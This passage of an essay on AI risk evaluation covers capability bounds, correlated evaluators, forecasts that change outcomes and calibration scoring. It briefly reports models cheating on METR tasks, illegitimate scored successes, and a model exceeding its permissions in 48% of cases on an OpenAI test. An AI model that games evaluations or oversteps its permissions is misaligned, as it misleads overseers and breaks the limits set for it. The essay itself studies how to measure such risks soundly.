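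Using logarithms doesn't fully solve the problem for capability either. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no scale on which one extra unit always means the same improvement. In data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 to 30 minutes. So if an evaluator's best estimate is 30 minutes, with bounds of 3 minutes and 5 hours, both bounds are a factor of ten from the estimate, but the upper bound is much further from it in difficulty.

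These failures weaken the fourth step of four-step elicitation, where the analyst rescales the range. They don't count against asking for the bounds.

### Tests that set a floor

Someone guessing a man's age from a photograph can find signs that he is older or younger, but a capability test gives clearer evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. If a model completes a task fairly, it can do that task. If it fails, the task may have been too hard, or the evaluators may have given it poor tools. METR tries to rule out poor tools by first testing different ones on a small set of tasks. It then runs each task in the main set six times and checks whether the model had a large enough budget. An attacker with months to spare might still get the model to do more.

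The lowest estimate therefore rests on what people have seen a model do, while the highest depends on what nobody has managed to get it to do yet. A test could limit the highest estimate if a dangerous model would pass it and this one fails, but such tests are running out. METR warns that its time-horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the suite it used until recently, in which only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long. New tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost more than a million dollars.

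METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), is partly an attempt to raise the ceiling. It presents results from a new suite with much longer tasks, including some that call for judgement. But the human completion times are mostly estimates, as Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, and the suite has few judgement tasks. In one of these, models designed evaluations for METR's researchers to use. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

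That failure may limit models' capabilities for a while. Faisal reports that METR rated one recent model "borderline above the bar" on this task, while a year ago it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". With so few tasks of this kind, an evaluator has little evidence for choosing a highest estimate for next year, or even for a better-equipped version of today's model.

Sometimes even the evaluator can't settle what counts as a pass. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model cheated on some tasks. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. They come from three scoring rules, so they aren't a three-point estimate, and the 95% interval around the middle one runs from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting the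 attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, which nobody knows. The highest figure is far outside the range that the suite can measure.

Tests can also make models look better than they are. Metavert cites a METR review of tasks longer than eight hours, in which at least 16% of the runs scored as successes were illegitimate. Real work may also be harder than test tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) examined the task lengths that models handle with 80% success inside OpenAI and Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

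Naam's multiples overstate the problem with METR's own measurements, because Naam makes the comparison with extrapolations from a different index. Some of the work employees gave the models may also have been impossible. But the basic objection is right. A test score is a lower bound on performance only for tasks like those in the test, so an evaluator estimating the risk of a real attack needs to lower it for messier real-world conditions as well as raise it for better tools.

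A single question about the highest value can't easily cover both adjustments to the measured score. A team could first ask what the model could do on the same tasks with the best tools and unlimited attempts, then how much of that performance would carry over to an attack. Asking separately for the highest value matters more when the evidence is one-sided, because an evaluator might otherwise write down the measured score and stop. One-sided evidence also makes the question harder to answer well, so the truth will probably fall below an AI evaluator's upper bound less often than it did in experiments on general knowledge.

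### Shared evidence and interested judges

In a typical advice experiment, the judge and the adviser separately guess a man's age from the same face, and neither has a stake in the answer. AI evaluators often rely on the same few tests. In SaferAI's cyber study, Murray and colleagues had both human experts and language models link risk to results on the same two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. If both benchmarks omit something that matters to attackers, every estimate may be wrong in the same direction.

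Adding evaluators does little to reduce error when their errors are strongly correlated. Suppose each evaluator has a typical error of 10 points, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging five evaluators' estimates reduces the typical error to 7.7 points. Averaging twenty reduces it only to 7.2, and no number of evaluators will get it below about 7.1. A team would do better to find one person with different evidence.

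Wrongly assuming independence can do more damage than that. Take Lohn's two experts again, with probabilities of 15% and 20% and no ignorance. If each has separate evidence, the combined probability is 4.2%, because each expert's reasons for doubt add to the other's. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works roughly like an average and, with equal weights, gives about 17%. The answers differ by a factor of four, and a team that knew only the experts' probabilities could easily choose the wrong method.

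An evaluator can receive an earlier assessment without the evidence behind it. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, which is plausible, was that the material was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but an outsider who wants to revise its estimate can't check how much of the underlying evidence they have already counted, so they can't work out how much weight the estimate deserves.

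Evaluators may also have a stake in the answer, whereas participants in the experiments earned at most a small bonus for accuracy. Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice at AI companies as "if-then", meaning that a company has to add safeguards when a test result crosses a threshold. Safeguards can cost money and delay a release, so someone who works for the developer has a reason to give an estimate just below the threshold. A researcher who wants the risk taken seriously has a reason to give one above it, and so might a company that wants its model to seem impressive. This doesn't show that anyone has skewed an estimate, but the experiments didn't test people with these incentives.

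Having evaluators record their estimates before they see other figures helps with some of these problems. It preserves whatever differences they had, though it can't make two people independent if they have read the same test report. A dated first estimate also makes it easier to notice if someone's number later moves towards a convenient value. Hiding the old estimate but leaving the threshold at the top of the form would be a mistake, because an evaluator who reads "safeguards required at 20%" before making a judgement may anchor on that number too.

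### Forecasts that change the outcome

People commission risk estimates to act on them, so an estimate can change the outcome it predicts, whereas the predictions in Clausen and Welsh's football experiment did not affect the scores.

Suppose a company adds safeguards whenever the estimated chance of serious misuse is 10% or more, and the safeguards lower that chance from 20% to 2%. If an evaluator reports 20%, the company adds the safeguards and the chance falls to 2%. If the evaluator anticipates this and reports 2%, the company doesn't add them and the chance stays at 20%. Any single estimate will therefore be wrong once the company has acted on it. Careful thought about bounds won't help either, because a range of 1% to 25% would contain both values, but the company couldn't use it to decide whether to add safeguards.

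The solution is to ask separately how likely the harm is if the company releases the model as it is, and how likely it is with the safeguards. Each question can have its own lowest, highest and best estimate. This doubles the number of answers, but the company needs both sets anyway to decide whether the safeguards are worth having. It also makes the estimates harder to score, because nobody can observe the outcome of the release that didn't happen.

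Old hazard estimates need the same labels. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test the company built after an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without OpenAI's product safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. The drop may have come from training aimed at this behaviour or from more general improvements. An evaluator who started from 48% and adjusted downwards would probably have stopped well above 0%. Capability rose between the two models while this hazard fell, so using the capability trend to update an old hazard figure could make that figure less accurate.

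The 0% could then become a bad anchor too. If a model never misbehaves in 100 independent test runs, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as 3%. And if a company adds safeguards and a year passes without incident, the next evaluator may take this as evidence that the original 20% was exaggerated. But it is evidence about the model with safeguards, and someone deciding whether to remove them needs an estimate of the risk without them.

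## How can the procedure be tested when most risks never resolve?

A team can calculate an evaluator's calibration only if it eventually learns the true values. For a catastrophe it may never learn them, and years without one are weak evidence about who was right. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report a survey of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists. Respondents estimated the probability that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. A quarter of the answers were 0.005% or lower, and a quarter were 1% or higher. If no such outbreak occurs in 2028, a forecaster who said 0.005% will have given that result a probability of 99.995%, and one who said 1% will have given it 99%. Even if the yearly risk stayed constant, it would take about 300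 years without an outbreak for the evidence to favour the lower forecast by 20 to 1.

Agreement among experts can't replace missing outcomes as a test, because experts can share a mistake. Most of the same forecasters overestimated how well novices would do in a laboratory trial. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's result and one another's forecasts, and their estimates of outbreak risk were much closer together. They may have learned from the trial or copied one another, but either way there was still no outcome to check the new estimates against.

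### Questions that resolve soon

The trial shows how a team can check forecasts against results when a question resolves within months. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes how 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and others with language models as well. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet-only group and 27% of the language-model group to complete the three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% (five people) and 5.2% (four people).

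With so few successes, the true rate for people with language models could plausibly be from about 1% to 13%. The result is strong evidence against a forecast of 27% but can't distinguish 5% from 10%. A team that scores forecasts against such a trial should ask evaluators to predict the figure the trial will report, because nobody will observe the underlying rate.

It is easier to arrange a test using a benchmark score that a developer hasn't yet released, but evaluators can make different mistakes about benchmarks and uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, and experts had given them 24.6%. Forecasters in that tournament underestimated what models would achieve on tests,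 whereas those in the later survey overestimated how much models would help novices. A procedure that corrects one error could make the other worse, so a team should test it on both kinds of question.

Accuracy on short-term questions also does not show whose long-term estimates to trust. In the tournament, the correlation between this accuracy and people's views on long-term risks was close to zero. In the survey, the 15 people who best predicted the trial gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents.

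Individual forecasters in the tournament didn't beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. That rule gives the old figure a weight of 1. On slow-changing questions, an evaluator who is badly anchored on last quarter's estimate will look skilful, so a fair test also needs questions whose answers have changed.

### Test questions with known answers

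Cooke's classical model combines expert judgments, using test questions to decide how much weight to give each expert. The analyst knows the answers, or will soon, but the experts don't. Hanea and Nane (2021) describe the usual version in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. Experts give three values for each quantity, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

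These values divide the possible answers into four intervals. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two and 5% in the highest. The analyst measures the departure from this pattern as follows:

departure = 2 × number of questions × sum of [s × ln(s / p)]

Here s is the share of true values that fell in an interval, p is the expected share, and the sum covers all four intervals. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from the expected shares at least this much by chance. The table gives an example with ten questions.

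| True values in the four intervals, lowest to highest | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 |
| 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 |

The expert in the last row is overprecise, since six of the ten true values fall outside their 90% ranges. The first two experts are reasonably calibrated, and Hanea and Nane warn against drawing strong conclusions from the difference between them.

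A second score measures how informative the expert's values are, compared with spreading the probability evenly over the whole range of answers. The expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and an expert whose calibration score is below a chosen cut-off gets no weight. Calibration scores vary far more than information scores, so narrow ranges can't make up for poor calibration.

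Most experts do poorly on this test. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts had calibration scores below 0.05. In 63 studies with at least ten test questions, weighting experts by performance gave clearly better calibration than weighting them equally in 51% of cases and clearly worse calibration in 8%. These figures overstate the benefit of performance weighting, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to measure calibration.

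Ranges may be useful here even if they don't improve anyone's own best estimate. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2021), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed data from 530 experts. Combining the experts' whole distributions and taking the median gave better point forecasts than combining their medians directly. When the experts were also weighted by performance, the improvement was 65%.

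An AI safety team would have to choose its test questions carefully. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15, in the same format as the real questions and preferably on the same subject. They see no reason to assume that someone who does well at one kind of task will do well at another. The standard version also needs questions about quantities, such as hours of work or the number of successful groups out of 100, because a version for single events would need many more questions.

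Fifteen questions can also contain much less information than fifteen independent ones would. If a new model is unexpectedly good, a well-calibrated evaluator may underestimate all its benchmark scores and look badly calibrated because of one surprise. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, estimated that the 18 to 21 test questions in three social science studies carried the information of only 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. Asking about different models and different kinds of task would help more than adding another benchmark for the same model.

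Language models can answer many more test questions than people can. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies Cooke's weights to a panel of models answering exam questions. Accuracy rose from 85.85% with five test questions per subject to 87.42% with fifty. The gain is modest, and exam questions are unlike risk estimates, but asking models the extra questions takes little effort.

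### Logical consistency and planted evidence

Some errors can be detected without knowing the outcome. An evaluator who gives a 5% chance of an attack costing at least $10 million and a 3% chance of one costing at least $1 million must be wrong about at least one of them. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on ten rules of this kind. More consistent models tended to forecast more accurately, with correlations above 0.9 for some rules.

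Making forecasts more consistent doesn't always make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to obey certain consistency rules, but the adjusted forecasts were no more accurate and didn't become more consistent on other rules. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) compares several corrections using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not). Moving a set of forecasts to the nearest consistent set reduced this error by 2.8%. Asking a language model to remove the contradictions made the forecasts fully consistent but increased the error by 4%. The best method was a model trained to read the reasoning behind each forecast, which reduced the error by 9.3% and removed most of the inconsistency.

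Consistency checks are an especially poor test for anchoring, because an evaluator who copies every figure from last quarter's assessment will pass them all if that assessment was consistent.

Planted evidence is more useful because the team can know the right response in advance. Suppose that in an old assessment, a model succeeded in 10 of 50 test runs, or 20%. The team gives evaluators the results of 50 more runs of the same kind, with 20 successes, or 40%. The combined rate is 30%. An evaluator who answers 24% has given the old figure a weight of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5. The team can measure anchoring this way without waiting for an attack, but only when the evidence is simple enough to have a correct answer. With a mixture of test logs and incident reports, the team may know only which direction the estimate should move.

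### Scalable Delphi

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) combines several of these substitutes to judge panels of language models. The Delphi method collects anonymous expert estimates in rounds, with feedback between rounds. In this study, five personas run on one model replaced the experts. Lorenz and Fritz argue that any reliable estimator must be accurate on similar questions with known answers and must respond to relevant evidence. They treat agreement with human experts and sensible reasoning only as supporting evidence.

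For the first condition, Lorenz and Fritz hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, the estimates of two models from 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20 for guessing the average of the other results. The models probably weren't relying on memory, because their errors were about three to four times as large when they were asked to recall the scores on one benchmark without any context.

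In the second condition, they removed the names of the agents and the benchmark. The correlation fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another, so the panels had clearly been using those names.

The high correlations don't show that the panels got the overall level right, since a panel that doubled every true success rate would still score a perfect 1. The small average errors rule out an error like that on the benchmarks, but not for real attacks. On one benchmark, part of the correlation came from knowing that agents repair flaws more often than they find them. Within a single type of task, the correlation was at most 0.71. The panels' ranges were much less reliable than their best estimates, and contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

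The two models met both conditions but disagreed about the risks. SaferAI's ransomware study had a baseline of 10 groups of attackers. When Lorenz and Fritz asked how many groups there would be with the most capable AI in the study, the median was 27 for GPT-5.1 and 175 for Opus 4.1. The human median was 30, but that doesn't prove GPT-5.1's estimate correct, because all three panels had seen the same baseline.

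Feedback can also produce agreement on the wrong answer, as happened with another question. The briefing gave an average ransom of $550,000 and a payment rate of 30%. Four of the five Opus personas multiplied these figures and started from $165,000, although the question was meant to be only about victims who paid. The fifth understood it as intended and answered $575,000, but lowered its estimate to $275,000 after learning that it was unusually high. Lorenz and Fritz found the problem by reading the models' reasoning, and clearer wording fixed it.

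Lorenz and Fritz never removed the baseline from the attack questions, so their tests don't show how strongly it anchored the estimates.

### Scoring a range

Once a question resolves, the team needs to score the range. Hit rate alone isn't enough, because it rewards very wide ranges. An evaluator can also look perfectly calibrated at 80% by giving eight absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones.

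The interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) explain in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, penalises both width and misses. It applies to central ranges, which for 80% means a 10% chance that the truth is below the range and a 10% chance that it is above:

interval score = width + 10 × distance from the range to the truth, if the truth is outside

Lower scores are better. Suppose the true value is 12 hours. An evaluator's range of 4 to 8 hours is 4 hours wide and misses by 4, so it scores 4 + 10 × 4 = 44. A range of 3 to 15 hours contains the true value, so its score is just its width, 12. If the true value were 6 hours, both ranges would contain it and the narrower one would score better, with 4 against 12.

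The multiplier of 10 makes honesty the best strategy. Raising the upper bound by an hour always adds 1 to the width, but it reduces the penalty for missing by 10 whenever the truth is beyond the new bound. The evaluator should therefore keep raising the bound until the chance that the truth lies beyond it falls to 10%. The same reasoning applies to the lower bound. For a 90% range, the multiplier would be 20.

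A team using this score has to state on the form that the bounds should leave 10% on each side, and has to keep a few questions from deciding the result. Greenberg (2018), in *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training*, warns that one or two very bad predictions can dominate a score that has no limit. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' errors include so many extreme values that averages may not stabilize even in large samples. Taking logarithms of quantities such as hours or dollars before scoring reduces this problem and makes the choice of unit irrelevant. With logarithms, the two ranges in the example score 4.7 and 1.6.

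### An experiment that separates the ingredients

An experiment could test the format and the timing together by randomly assigning evaluators to four conditions.

| | Sees the earlier estimate first | Records an answer first |
|---|---|---|
| **Best estimate only** | Reads the earlier estimate and the evidence, then answers | Reads the evidence and answers, then sees the earlier estimate |
| **Three points** | The same, with a lowest, highest and best estimate | The same, with a lowest, highest and best estimate |

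Everyone would then reread the evidence and give a final answer in the same format, with the earlier estimate in view. Otherwise only the people in the right-hand column would get a second chance, and any advantage they showed might come from that extra chance.

The procedure should be tested on questions that resolve within weeks. For example, evaluators could read about a model and its results on some tasks, then estimate its success rate on others that the team has run but not published. To get realistic earlier estimates, the team would first put the same questions to a separate group. For each question, it would take one fairly low and one fairly high answer from that group, such as those at the 15th and 85th percentiles, and randomly choose which to show each evaluator as the earlier estimate. Every earlier estimate would then be somebody's honest answer, but chance would determine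 whether an evaluator saw a high or a low one.

For each condition, the difference between final estimates made after high and low figures gives the anchoring index. The error of the final best estimate shows whether less anchored estimates are also more accurate. The first answers in the right-hand column show what people estimate without an anchor. Interval scores can compare only the two three-point conditions, because the others have no ranges.

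This design doesn't separate the effect of giving a range from the effect of giving the bounds first. Separating them would require a third format, with the best estimate before the bounds, and about 50% more participants. The earlier experiments on order found effects close to zero, so the third format can probably wait.

Before participants start, the team should tell them that some of the background information will differ from person to person and that they will get a full explanation later. Once everyone has finished, the team should explain that it chose the earlier estimates at random. It should tell each person which estimates they saw, where those figures came from, what the true answers were and how far their own estimates moved, and then let them withdraw their data. None of the questions should come from a live safety decision, and the team should keep the selected figures out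 of its real files, where they could anchor the next assessment.

### How many people and how many questions?

The best available guess at the size of the effect is d = 0.285, the small gain in accuracy that Mandel and colleagues found from giving the bounds first. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the calculation is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.285² = 193

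Comparing the two formats would therefore require about 386 people, who could also be used to compare the two timings. If each person answered in both formats, and their accuracy in the two had a correlation of 0.5, about 97 people would be enough. It would be difficult to test both timings on the same person, because someone who has noticed the pattern of the earlier estimates may start to discount them.

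Testing whether a format reduces anchoring takes more people, because it compares the gap between estimates made after high and low anchors in one format with the same gap in the other. Detecting a change of 0.285 standard deviations in that gap would take about 1,540 people. In the hotel experiment, drawing a distribution reduced the gap by 0.30 standard deviations, so a team can't count on a much larger effect.

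The AI risk panels had seven to nine experts. Even if nine people all answered in both formats, the effect would have to be about 1.1 standard deviations, almost four times the expected size, for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Asking each person more questions averages out luck, but it can't remove lasting differences between people. The figure of 193 already assumes about 18 questions each, as in Mandel and colleagues' experiments. The table shows how the number of people would change if each person served in one condition and the errors one person makes on any two questions had a correlation of 0.2.

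| Questions per person | People per group |
|---|---|
| 5 | 285 |
| 10 | 221 |
| 18 | 193 |
| 40 | 174 |
| Unlimited | 158 |

Adding questions helps much more when each person answers in both formats, because differences in general ability then cancel out. If the format affected everyone equally, nine evaluators could detect the same effect with roughly 90 questions in each format, or 180 altogether. That is a lot of work for busy specialists, and 180 questions about the same few models would contain far less information than the calculation assumes.

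The choice of questions matters as well as their number. Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, measured where the true values fell within experts' stated distributions. In a study of ice sheets, differences between questions explained 55% of the variation, and differences between experts less than 2%. Every question should therefore appear in every condition, so that no format scores better just because its questions were easier.

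The same experiment would be much cheaper with models as the estimators. Lorenz and Fritz paid about $530 for the 3,715 model calls behind their reported results. A team could run all four conditions on hundreds of questions before asking any specialists. But the result might not hold for another model, let alone for people.
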